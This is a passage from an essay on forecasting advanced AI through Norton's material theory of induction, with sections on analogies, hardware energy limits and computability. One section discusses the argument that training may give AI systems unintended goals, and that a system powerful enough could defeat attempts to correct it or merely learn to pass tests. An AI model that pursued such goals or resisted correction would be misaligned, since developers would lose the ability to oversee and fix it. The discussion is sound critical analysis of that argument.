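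The move from meta-induction back to ordinary induction is more doubtful. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Tom Sterkenburg argues that this move requires a very strong empirical assumption about the success of science and at best justifies following science "for now". Henderson also criticises this step in *Crossing Levels* (2023), as does Bakshi in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*.

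Norton considers Reichenbach's solution to Hume's problem the best current one, but he compares anyone who relies on it to a drowning man clutching at straws. He is also impatient with "clever formal elaborations" of it. In *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, however, Schurz and Thorn present the material theory and meta-induction as complementary, and they agree with Norton that reliable rules for predicting events are local.

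Meta-induction is useful where people make similar predictions many times and learn the results. For example, it could combine forecasts of next month's token prices. But it is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best method available, which may be bad. It also needs a track record, and nobody has one for predicting the arrival of advanced AI.

### An induction with no local facts behind it

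Richard Dawid challenged Norton with an induction that seems reasonable although no local fact supports it. His example uses an imaginary dome that Norton had designed to show that Newton's physics is not always deterministic. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, sets out the case. A point-sized mass rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome, whose surface drops below the top by

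h = (2/3g) r^(3/2)

where r is the distance from the top along the surface and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The slope is such that the mass, once away from the top, accelerates at √r. Newton's equations then allow it to stay at the top for ever, but they also allow

r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

for all times t after T, with r equal to zero until then. The mass can start to slide at any time T and in any direction, with nothing to set it off. The equations don't even make some times more probable than others.

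Now suppose experimenters repeat the trial 20,000 times, and the mass always starts to slide after 16.8 seconds. (Dawid used 100 trials, and Peden increased the number to strengthen the case.) Most people would expect 16.8 seconds on the next trial. The only physics the experimenters have does not support that prediction, so Dawid concludes that "raw induction" is sometimes legitimate.

Norton replies that if the experimenters begin to suspect that their physics is incomplete, they will look for a better theory, and that theory will supply the warranting fact. If they remain certain that it is complete, they have no reason to expect 16.8 seconds again, just as a gambler who is certain that a roulette wheel is fair learns nothing from a long run of black.

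Peden finds neither answer adequate. The gambler knows that black has a probability of one half on every spin, but the experimenters know no probabilities. The 20,000 trials also don't count against their physics, because it never implied that such a pattern was unlikely. Peden still defends the material theory, using a local fact that Dawid and Norton missed. The trials form a finite population, and most large subsets of a finite population closely resemble the whole. In over 99% of subsets containing 20,000 trials, the share of 16.8-second slides is within one percentage point of the share among all trials. Every observed trial was such a slide, so almost all trials probably are, and the next one probably will be too. With Dawid's original 100 trials, the margin would have to be about 13 points in the least favourable case to cover 99% of subsets.

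The arithmetic is correct, but it describes all the possible subsets, and the experimenters have only one, the earliest trials. That subset could be one of the rare misleading ones if the dome changes with use or an assistant records only the trials that fit. Peden replies that the inference stands unless the experimenters have evidence of such a problem. This is a default presumption in favour of large samples, and Norton rejected Alan Baker's similar default. Peden also has to assume that "slides after 16.8 seconds", unlike "grue", is a suitable property to generalise. He concedes that Norton's theory has no developed account of what overrides such an inference.

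Norton is more consistent if he rejects raw induction and accepts the odd-sounding consequence. People expect 16.8 seconds again because they suspect a hidden cause, and after 20,000 identical trials they would find it hard not to. The physics of the dome is imaginary, but some real theories leave as much open. Peden mentions the Mundell–Fleming model in economics, which implies that a small open economy can't sustainably combine free movement of capital, a controlled exchange rate and control of its own monetary conditions, but leaves open which two a government will choose. A forecaster with a smooth curve of AI progress and no theory of what produces it is in much the same position as Dawid's experimenters, and has the same reason to look for a cause.

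### Support still owed in a young field

Norton's answer to the regress works best for mature sciences. He says that in a mature science the justification for induction is spread over the whole network of supporting facts, and no single fact provides it, much as no single part of an organism makes it alive. He grants that in a new science the network is incomplete and justification "might be only partial", because scientists use some hypotheses before anyone has supported them.

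Norton offers no short proof that the whole network is sound, even for a mature science. Scientists have to check it piece by piece. He trusts the result because anyone who found an unsupported piece could build a career on the discovery, so a science that has long survived such scrutiny probably has none. This argument is itself an induction, warranted by facts about how scientists behave and what they can test. Those facts give much less assurance about AI forecasting, because the field is young, AI systems change within months, and long-range forecasts take years to test.

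Mutual support can also make a young field look sounder than it is. Suppose a forecaster believes that benchmark scores measure general ability, and that general ability rises with training compute. If scores measure ability, their rise with compute is evidence that ability rises with compute, and if ability rises with compute, the rise in scores is evidence that they measure ability. The ellipses and the inverse-square law form the same kind of arch, but the inverse-square law could also draw on Kepler's third law. The forecaster's two beliefs rest on the same scores, so both lose their support if larger models score higher mainly because they have memorised more of the questions. The forecaster needs further evidence, such as models with higher scores also doing better at unfamiliar work that resembles none of the benchmarks.

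Until someone provides support for the hypothesis, the forecast is conditional on it, and the forecaster should be able to name a result that would count as failure. Otherwise, the duty to give up an unsupported inference means little. Zhu met that duty by withdrawing the result about the price per task.

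## What remains when historical comparisons are rejected

Many forecasts about AI start from historical comparisons. One forecast is that AI will take decades to transform offices, because electricity took decades to transform factories. Another is that AI systems will not want what their developers trained them to want, because natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. Critics often answer that AI is different, and defenders answer with more similarities, but on Norton's account of analogy neither answer is enough.

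### Norton on analogy

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton starts from a pattern of argument in an old logic textbook by George Joyce. Two things share one property, one of them has a further property, so the other has it too. Galileo reasoned roughly this way when he compared moving dark shapes on the Moon to the shadows of mountains on Earth and concluded that the Moon has mountains. But some of the Moon's depressions look like seas, and they contain no water. Heat passes from hot regions to cold ones much as a fluid spreads, so scientists concluded that heat, like a fluid, is never created or destroyed. Joule and others refuted this by showing that work can turn into heat.

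A longer list of similarities would not have prevented the mistake about heat, which resembled a fluid in many ways. To rule out bad analogies, Joyce required a causal connection between the shared property and the inferred one. Norton objects that bad analogies often pass this test. For example, living underwater is causally connected to having gills, but whales live underwater and breathe air. More recent philosophers, including Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha, have proposed fuller schemes for weighing similarities against differences, but Norton thinks these still leave the decisive weighing to the user's intuition.

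Norton argues that an analogy supports a conclusion only through a fact that holds in both cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy". For Galileo, this was the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the Moon as they do on Earth. Given that fact, he used simple geometry to work out that the highest lunar mountain was about four miles high. The Earth was only a convenient illustration, and Norton remarks that a face turning towards a lantern would have done as well, since the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

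Another of his examples shows how scientists test a common fact. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid, and in 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the comparison to explain how a uranium nucleus could split after capturing a neutron. The molecules inside a drop pull the surface molecules inwards, which gives the drop an energy proportional to its surface area. Suppose that a nucleus behaves the same way. If it has A protons and neutrons in total, its volume is proportional to A, so its surface energy is proportional to A^(2/3). The protons also repel one another. If there are Z of them, the energy of that repulsion is proportional to Z² divided by the radius, or Z²/A^(1/3). The ratio of repulsion to surface energy is therefore proportional to

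Z² / A

The full calculation puts the limit of stability at about 42. Above that, the slightest disturbance would split the nucleus. Uranium-238 has 92 protons and a ratio of about 36, which is close to the limit, while the ratio for ordinary iron is about 12.

The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed three similarities between nuclei and drops, and some serious differences, such as the fact that quantum mechanics governs the particles in a nucleus. They then derived predictions from the drop model and compared them with measurements, rather than weighing the similarities against the differences. The model accounted well for when nuclei split, but it spaced the energies of their excited states too widely. "Is a nucleus like a drop?" and "Is AI like electricity?" are therefore bad questions, because the answer depends on what is being predicted.

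Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule separates good analogies from bad ones. But he objects that people often discover the fact two cases have in common only after drawing the analogy between them. For example, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. One might guess by analogy that of all boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is correct, and it was reasonable before anyone stated the general theorem that covers both cases.

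Norton replies that his theory is about what makes an analogy good, not how scientists find good ones. As with any other induction, the reasoner need not know the fact that warrants the analogy. Much of the dispute disappears because Bartha is defending a weaker conclusion. He thinks an analogy can make a hypothesis worth investigating if at least one of the features that mattered in the old case is present in the new one, and none is known to be absent. That seems right, and it suits comparisons with AI, where the common fact is usually in doubt, though meeting this condition does not yet give us a reason to believe a prediction.

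### From rejecting precedents to rejecting induction

Someone who rejects every precedent for advanced AI may seem to have rejected too much. The argument goes like this:

1. All support for a prediction comes from past cases that resemble the new one closely enough.
2. Someone who rejects every precedent for advanced AI holds that no past case resembles it closely enough.
3. That person must therefore hold that nothing supports any prediction about advanced AI.
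4. The reason for rejecting each precedent is that advanced AI differs from it in some way.
5. Every future event differs from every past event in some way, if only in its date, and no general rule determines which differences matter.
6. Someone who rejects every precedent for advanced AI must therefore reject induction altogether, including the inference that bread will nourish us tomorrow.

Norton does not discuss this argument, but his theory implies that step 1 is false. Support comes from facts, and comparing AI with a whole past case is only one way to find them. Suppose a forecaster rejects the comparison with electricity because AI might help firms reorganise themselves. She has given up one fact that the two cases were supposed to share, that firms are always slow to adopt this kind of technology. She can still infer that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power will turn nearly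 all of it into heat, because that inference rests on the conservation of energy and not on the history of electrification.

Step 5 is true, but facts about the subject can determine which differences matter even though no general rule does. For example, the date does not affect the melting point of bismuth, but it greatly affects the price of a computer chip. The forecaster can therefore reject one comparison because of a difference without implying that every difference rules out every comparison. She cannot reject a precedent just by saying that AI is unprecedented, or accept one just by saying that AI is a technology. To reject one, she has to say which supposedly shared fact does not hold in both cases, and why.

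A defender of precedent can reply that people learned all these facts from past cases too. Physicists learned about energy by experiment, researchers learn how loss falls with training compute by training models, and economists learn about adoption by studying firms. If past cases support the facts, and the facts support the prediction, the forecaster still relies on precedents, but uses them to support the individual facts instead of the prediction as a whole.

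This reply is right that the evidence for a forecast comes from the past. A forecaster who distrusted everything people learned before advanced AI would have nothing to forecast with, and could not consistently extrapolate a trend from past data. The objection that the chain of supporting facts may never end also applies to facts about parts as much as to any others.

But comparisons between whole cases may still be weak. We can safely apply the conservation of energy to a data centre because the evidence for it comes from many kinds of physical system, most of them nothing like a data centre. Claims about how whole economies absorb a major technology have far less support, because there have been only a few such technologies. Comparing parts instead of wholes often gives us thousands of cases to draw on rather than a handful.

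Predicting from facts about the parts also brings in a new risk, because those facts determine what the whole will do only if one also knows how the parts combine. Two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Similarly, facts about chips, training methods and investment might all have held separately for years, yet an AI system that improved chips and training methods, and attracted more investment as a result, could connect them in a way that no record covers. Predicting an explosion of progress from that connection requires evidence about how strong it is, as does predicting that the old rates will continue, which assumes that the connection is weak.

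### Electrification and slow adoption

Electric generators had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station, according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises a 1990 paper in which the economist Paul David explained the delay. Computers also seemed to be doing little for productivity at the time, and David suggested that a long delay is normal for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is useful across most of the economy.

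Some of the details come from Warren Devine, another historian of electrification, whose account Protocolized's *Durable AI Adoption* retells. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft, and the machines had to stand where the shaft could drive them. The first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shaft, so work went on much as before. About 25 years later, manufacturers began to give each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. Most of the gains came from that rearrangement.

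In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They predict that its transformative economic and social effects will take decades, even though AI methods may improve quickly. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. Developers build models, developers turn the models into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws change. The last stage often requires many people to act together.

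The common fact this comparison needs is that the large gains from a general-purpose technology come only after organisations rebuild their work around it, and that this rebuilding takes decades.

The evidence for the first part is fairly good, because Devine's history provides a correlation and also explains why a motor attached to the old shaft could not do much. The evidence that rebuilding takes decades is weaker. Factory owners had to replace shafts, machines and sometimes whole buildings, whereas the obstacles in an office that uses AI over the internet are habits, contracts, legal duties and managers who disagree. These can also cause long delays. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of not modernising are obvious. But we can't infer from the history of factories how long such delays last.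 The figure of decades comes from a process whose slowest steps were partly physical, so records of how quickly firms are adopting AI are better evidence about the present case.

The comparison with electric motors could fail for two reasons. First, an advanced AI system might plan a firm's reorganisation and write the software for it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. Second, a system that could do a whole job might not require any reorganisation, because it could take over the job as the previous worker left it, with the same emails, forms and meetings. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related worry about what work people would turn to if machines replaced brain power.

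Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. A more capable system does not make a regulator decide sooner or persuade rival hospitals to share their records. How much these limits matter depends on how much of the delay they cause. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to reorganise, four for planning and six for approvals, negotiations and retraining. If AI makes the planning ten times faster and changes nothing else, the reorganisation still takes 6.4 years. If planning had taken nine of the ten years, the same speedup would reduce the total to 1.9 years.

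Nobody has measured that split for advanced AI, and it could change. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, and they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Governments could drop the approvals, and a firm that feared its competitors could hand decisions to AI systems before it understood them. A new company could also organise around AI from the start, although it would still need time to win customers from older ones. The common fact therefore depends partly on choices people have yet to make, which is much weaker support than the liquid drop had.

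The comparison is about the economy as a whole, so its range is limited even if the common fact is true. It supports the prediction that hospitals, courts and old manufacturers will be slow to get the full benefit of AI. It gives little reason to expect slow adoption inside the companies that develop AI, which can use a new system on the day they finish it and have few outsiders to persuade. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research can therefore accept nearly everything David and Devine found. Narayanan and Kapoor need separate arguments about what limits research to reject the forecast of faster AI research.

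They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their view, because it concerns AI's effects and allows for rapid progress in what AI systems can do. This is consistent, but it makes stating what would count against the view more important. They accept that the view will face a harder test once AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, reach the ability that large effects would require. Large gains within a few years in organisations that had changed little else would be strong evidence that the common fact does not hold for AI.

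### Evolution and unintended goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare the training of AI to natural selection. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants. It produced people who like sweet food and sex, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time, but who don't want above all to spread their genes. People now drink diet soda and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in a similar way. Training favours parameters that score well. The resulting system may have goals, meaning outcomes it tends to bring about in many different circumstances, that fit the developers' intentions during training but depart from them when the system has new options.

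The common fact would have to be roughly that selecting systems by their results tends to produce goals that correlate with those results during selection but diverge from them when circumstances change.

Human beings are good evidence that this can happen, and so are other animals. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which is the sea on a natural beach but the street lamps near a town. But all these examples come from natural selection, so using them to support the general claim is like using many samples of one element to support a claim about every element. Extending the claim to the training of neural networks requires a reason to think that the examples turned out as they did because the process selected by results, rather than because of something peculiar to genes.

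The weaker claim that unintended goals are possible needs no evidence from biology. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, training scores can't show which one a system has learned. This is Goodman's puzzle again, and it doesn't establish that unintended goals are likely. Their likelihood depends on the training method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to produce some generalisations rather than others that fit the data equally well.

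Critics of the comparison between natural selection and training point to differences in how the two processes work. Natural selection acts on a genome, which builds a brain, which then learns from its own experience for years. Selection never corrects what a particular person has learned, whereas every step of training adjusts the parameters that produce a system's behaviour. Natural selection also had no foresight, so it could not prepare our ancestors for contraception. Developers can anticipate unusual situations, test a system in them, and retrain it if they dislike what it does.

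On this view, a child's upbringing may be a closer comparison than evolution, and it suggests a more hopeful conclusion, since many children grow up sharing much of what their parents value. But counting similarities won't determine which comparison is better, because each one needs a fact that is true of both AI systems and the case they are compared to. Children are born with dispositions, such as a wish for approval, that help them learn from their parents, and AI systems may have nothing equivalent.

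Defenders of the evolution comparison can answer that training, however direct, still depends only on what a system does. Nobody yet knows how to specify a goal in the parameters, so developers reward behaviour and hope the system acquires the goal they intended. Retraining a system after it fails a test may give it that goal or only make it better at passing that kind of test. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that developers cannot safely rehearse the situation that matters most, in which a system is powerful enough to defeat any attempt to correct it.

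These replies are good reasons not to assume that direct adjustment solves the problem, but they do not supply the missing common fact. If nobody can observe how systems that powerful behave, then nobody has observed them developing unintended goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares need some other fact to connect the behaviour of weaker systems to that of powerful ones. Their book predicts disaster with great confidence, much more than the history of our species can support on its own.

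By Bartha's standard, the comparison makes unintended goals worth investigating, because evolution and training both select by results and nobody has shown that the directness of training removes the danger. Developers can also train many systems under different conditions and see which goals they acquire, which biologists could not do with human evolution. Such experiments would support or undermine the prediction whether or not natural selection ever did anything similar.

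## Physical limits on computing hardware

If physics sets a minimum energy for each operation a computer performs, a given supply of energy supports only so many operations, no matter who builds the computer. Some such limits follow from general laws and hold for every machine, while others hold only for present transistors or training methods. Limits of the second kind are much closer to what AI companies are doing now, but engineers have more ways to get around them.

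### The cost of erasing a bit

To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasure must release heat. Two possible states of the memory become one, and on his view the second law of thermodynamics requires a matching increase in disorder somewhere else. The minimum heat is

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

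Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times the minimum.

That ratio exaggerates the room for improvement because one operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors to do one operation on 4-bit numbers, and a 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as many. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy for a 16-bit operation is between 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The H100 uses 5,000 to 500,000 times that minimum. Newer chips are more efficient than the H100, but by far smaller factors.

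### Norton's dispute with the standard theory

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but Norton is one of its leading critics. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013), Norton calls the subject a "muddle" and rejects the usual argument for the principle. Erasing a bit reduces the number of values the data might have. But the memory cell has as many physical states available afterwards as before, so Norton sees no reduction that would require heat to be released.

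His more general argument concerns random thermal motion. The standard theory assumes that any step other than erasure can release as little heat as desired if it runs slowly enough. Such a step stays almost perfectly balanced, and a tiny push moves it forward. That push is enough for a large machine, but thermal motion overwhelms it at the scale of a single molecule. Norton imagines one molecule of gas holding up a piston. The piston has to be so light that the molecule's collisions throw it up and down through the whole height of the cylinder, which prevents the slow, controlled movement the theory assumes.

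If a step creates an amount of entropy ΔS, the odds that it has finished rather than slipped back are

P₂/P₁ = e^(ΔS/k)

Creating Landauer's k ln 2 of entropy gives odds of only 2 to 1 that a step succeeds. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k of entropy, which means releasing about 3kT of heat, and 25k gives odds of 72 billion to 1. Even at 72 billion to 1, a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would fail about 14,000 times a second if each operation took a single step. Norton concludes that the minimum heat a computation releases depends on how many physical steps it takes, not on whether those steps erase anything.

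Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, defend a proof of Landauer's principle from the second law. If a machine could erase bits while producing less heat than the principle requires, someone could use it to convert heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. Norton had proposed ways to erase a bit without producing heat, by checking the bit and acting only if it is a 1. Ladyman and Robertson (2014), in *Going Round in Circles*, reply that whatever checks the bit then holds a copy of it, so the information still exists. They also object that a computer's circuits drive each step forward, whereas Norton's calculation treats the step as if it had to wait for a favorable chance fluctuation. They concede that he may be right about very small systems but deny that he has proved it.

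The dispute has since narrowed. In 2021 the philosopher Wayne Myrvold published a proof of the principle that does not assume perfectly balanced steps. In *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, Myrvold and Norton (2023) agree that this proof is compatible with Norton's result. Norton counts the heat produced by whatever drives the computation, which Myrvold leaves out. Norton's accounting is the relevant one for a data centre, because its owners pay for the energy used to drive the chips as well as the energy used inside them.

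In the terms of the material theory, Landauer's principle is a contested warranting fact, and how much the dispute matters depends on the prediction. Even if the true minimum is 25kT per switch, about 36 times Landauer's figure, the H100 still uses at least 140 times that minimum, so no forecast for the next few years depends on who is right. The dispute matters more for reversible computing, a proposal to build chips that erase almost nothing. The standard theory allows such chips, in principle, to use arbitrarily little energy per operation, but Norton argues that every step requires some minimum energy. A forecaster who expects reversible chips to remove the energy limit is therefore relying on the disputed part of the standard theory.

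### How far present transistors can improve

Nearly all present chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the two main uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

E = nQ + nCℓV²

Here E is the energy per operation and n is the number of switches, each of which charges about one wire. Q is the energy per switch, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, ℓ is the average length of a wire, and V is the supply voltage. The ranges they considered possible for 4-bit operations were:

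| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The energy spent on wires depends on the square of the voltage, so reducing the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that energy by a factor of 49. Capacitance has hardly changed since 2007. The range for the energy per switch includes Norton's 25kT, about 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature, because engineers also have to spend extra energy on reliability.

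Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. Their central estimate of the limit is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. The spread is wide because most of the input ranges are informed judgments. They call the analysis crude and expect others to improve on it.

The estimate also excludes reversible chips, analogue chips, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory. Changes in design can invalidate this kind of estimate, as an earlier forecast shows. In the early 2000s the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected that leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle, would soon account for most of a processor's power. Leakage had grown from about 0.01% of the power used for switching to about 10% as transistors shrank. But a 2014 study put leakage below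 2% of a processor's energy use, and the FinFET, a newer shape of transistor, leaks far less than its predecessors.

The physical limit also does not determine when hardware will reach it. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, as Ho and colleagues report for graphics chips, a 207-fold improvement from the H100 would take about 21 years. If it grows 1.34-fold a year, a rate measured on whole AI supercomputers, the same improvement would take about 18 years. Both estimates assume that the rate stays constant until the limit, and nothing in the physics supports that assumption.

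### Moving data

Chips also use energy and time to move data. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, reading a 16-bit number from external memory takes around 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic done with it. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so it sits idle unless it uses each byte many times.

A large training run adds traffic between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a run could get before this traffic slowed it down. Part of the work has to happen in sequence, because each layer of the network needs the output of the one before. The program also has to finish adjusting the parameters after one batch of tokens before it starts on the next.

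Suppose a model has N parameters and D blocks of layers, and that training uses 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of b tokens. Each block requires four matrix multiplications in sequence, two on the way forward through the network and two on the way back. If τ is the shortest possible time for one of them, including communication, the training time t must satisfy

t ≥ 4Dτ × (20N / b)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take τ as 9 microseconds, D as 100 and b as 4 million. Each adjustment then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion fit in three months. The largest model that could finish training in that time has about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters and needs about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More chips would not help, because the delay comes from steps that must run one after another. Well before that limit, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for H100s, the chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for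 data. That threshold was roughly a hundred times the largest training run when the paper appeared.

Only part of this limit is physical. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so signals across a large site can't become much faster, but most of the 9-microsecond delay comes from overheads in chips and networks. Cutting that delay tenfold would raise the maximum about a hundredfold. The limit depends even more on a fact about learning, which is how large a batch can usefully be. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond some size they stop making each adjustment more useful. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows slowly as runs get larger. If it grows as fast as researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek have reported, the point where chips start to be used inefficiently rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider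 that optimistic, but they say the question has had very little study.

### Power and the largest sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents data on 500 systems built since 2019. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, and their power needs doubled every year. Operations per joule improved by a factor of only 1.34 each year, so most of the growth came from using more electricity. The data cover perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, though coverage of the largest systems is better. The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

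By November 2026 the largest site was the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates such figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other losses would bring the site's total to about 1,240 megawatts. Doubling every year from Colossus would have given about 950 megawatts, so growth has been slightly faster than the earlier trend.

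The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, again not counting cooling. This is better evidence about 2028 than the trend line, since the builders have already started work. It is much weaker evidence about 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so many of the sites that will matter in 2030 don't exist yet.

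Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends continued, the leading system would need 9 gigawatts in June 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. No existing industrial facility uses that much. They expect power to be the main constraint, and suggest that companies may split training runs between several sites. A 9-gigawatt site is physically possible, but whether anyone builds one depends on power stations, grid connections, permits and money. Likewise, the number of factories companies build limits the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

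### One gigawatt for 100 days

These figures make it possible to work out one bound in full. A site that draws one gigawatt for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, uses

10⁹ W × 8.64 × 10⁶ s = 8.64 × 10¹⁵ J

Colossus can do at most 2.0 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second on 300 megawatts. That is 6.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, about half the figure for the H100 alone, because the site also has to power networks, cooling and other equipment. Training runs achieve only part of the maximum speed, and Pilz and colleagues assume 40%. The training compute is then

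8.64 × 10¹⁵ × 6.7 × 10¹¹ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At 20 tokens per parameter, this would train a model with about 4.4 trillion parameters on 88 trillion tokens. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the number of operations, though each would be less precise. The bound rises steeply with efficiency:

| Assumed efficiency, 16-bit operations | FLOP per joule | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
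| 207 times Colossus (central CMOS limit) | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Landauer's minimum, 48,000 erasures each | 7.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10³¹ |
| Landauer's minimum, 480 erasures each | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10³³ |

The first row is the best supported because it describes hardware that exists, but better chips will make it obsolete. The last two rows hold for any chip that erases bits in the usual way, but they are too high to affect anyone's plans. The second row shows why the limits have to be checked against one another. A run of 4.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP is well past the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100s to spend much of their time waiting for data, so the assumption of 40% would hold only if networks or training methods had improved along with the chips.

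Physics supports some firm predictions. A one-gigawatt site that completed 10³⁵ operations in 100 days would have only enough energy per operation to erase about 30 bits at room temperature. The lowest estimate for a 16-bit operation is 480 bit erasures. Even someone who knew nothing else about the site could therefore reject a claim that it would complete that many operations, unless it used reversible chips or much less precise arithmetic.

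### From ceilings to forecasts

A forecaster cannot work out from these ceilings alone when someone will complete a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. The date also depends on how fast companies build sites and improve chips, and on whether they keep paying for both. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so money may run out long before companies reach the physical limits. A site's owners may also divide its capacity among many uses, so a single run may not use all of it.

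The physical limits don't show what a system could do either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt would power 50 million of them. Energy is therefore no reason to think advanced AI is impossible, though the brain isn't evidence that engineers will learn to match it. Predicting abilities from training compute requires facts about how loss falls as compute grows and which abilities come with lower loss. It also requires facts about software, because a better training method can get more from the same number of operations.

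## Computability, complexity and the limits of learning

Physics limits how many operations a machine can perform. Computer science adds theorems about what no program can do in any number of operations, and about problems where the computation required grows too fast with input size for any plausible machine. Some researchers have used such results to argue that advanced AI is impossible, or at least far out of reach.

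### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input. D uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text, and then does the opposite. It runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". If D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is right about every program.

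This is the halting problem, and mathematicians call problems of this kind undecidable. Henry Rice later extended the result to almost every question about what programs output. For example, no test can tell for every program whether it will ever print a given sentence.

The prediction that no AI system will solve the halting problem is about as safe as a prediction can be, but it depends on a fact about physics as well as on Turing's theorem. Turing's proof concerns an idealised machine that follows rules step by step. It covers every real machine only if no physical device can compute something that the idealised one can't. Nobody has found such a device, but that evidence is empirical, and one could in principle exist.

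The theorem rules out a program that is right about every case, but allows one that is right about billions of cases and answers "don't know" to the rest. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the halting problem either, so the theorem doesn't stop a machine from matching them.

Real computers also have finite memory, which makes their halting problem solvable in principle. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. But with only 300 bits, checking this could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, which is too many to run in practice.

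### Problems that cost too much

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. If n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At one operation per step, 2ⁿ steps would take more than 500 times the training compute that a one-gigawatt site as efficient as Colossus could supply in 100 days.

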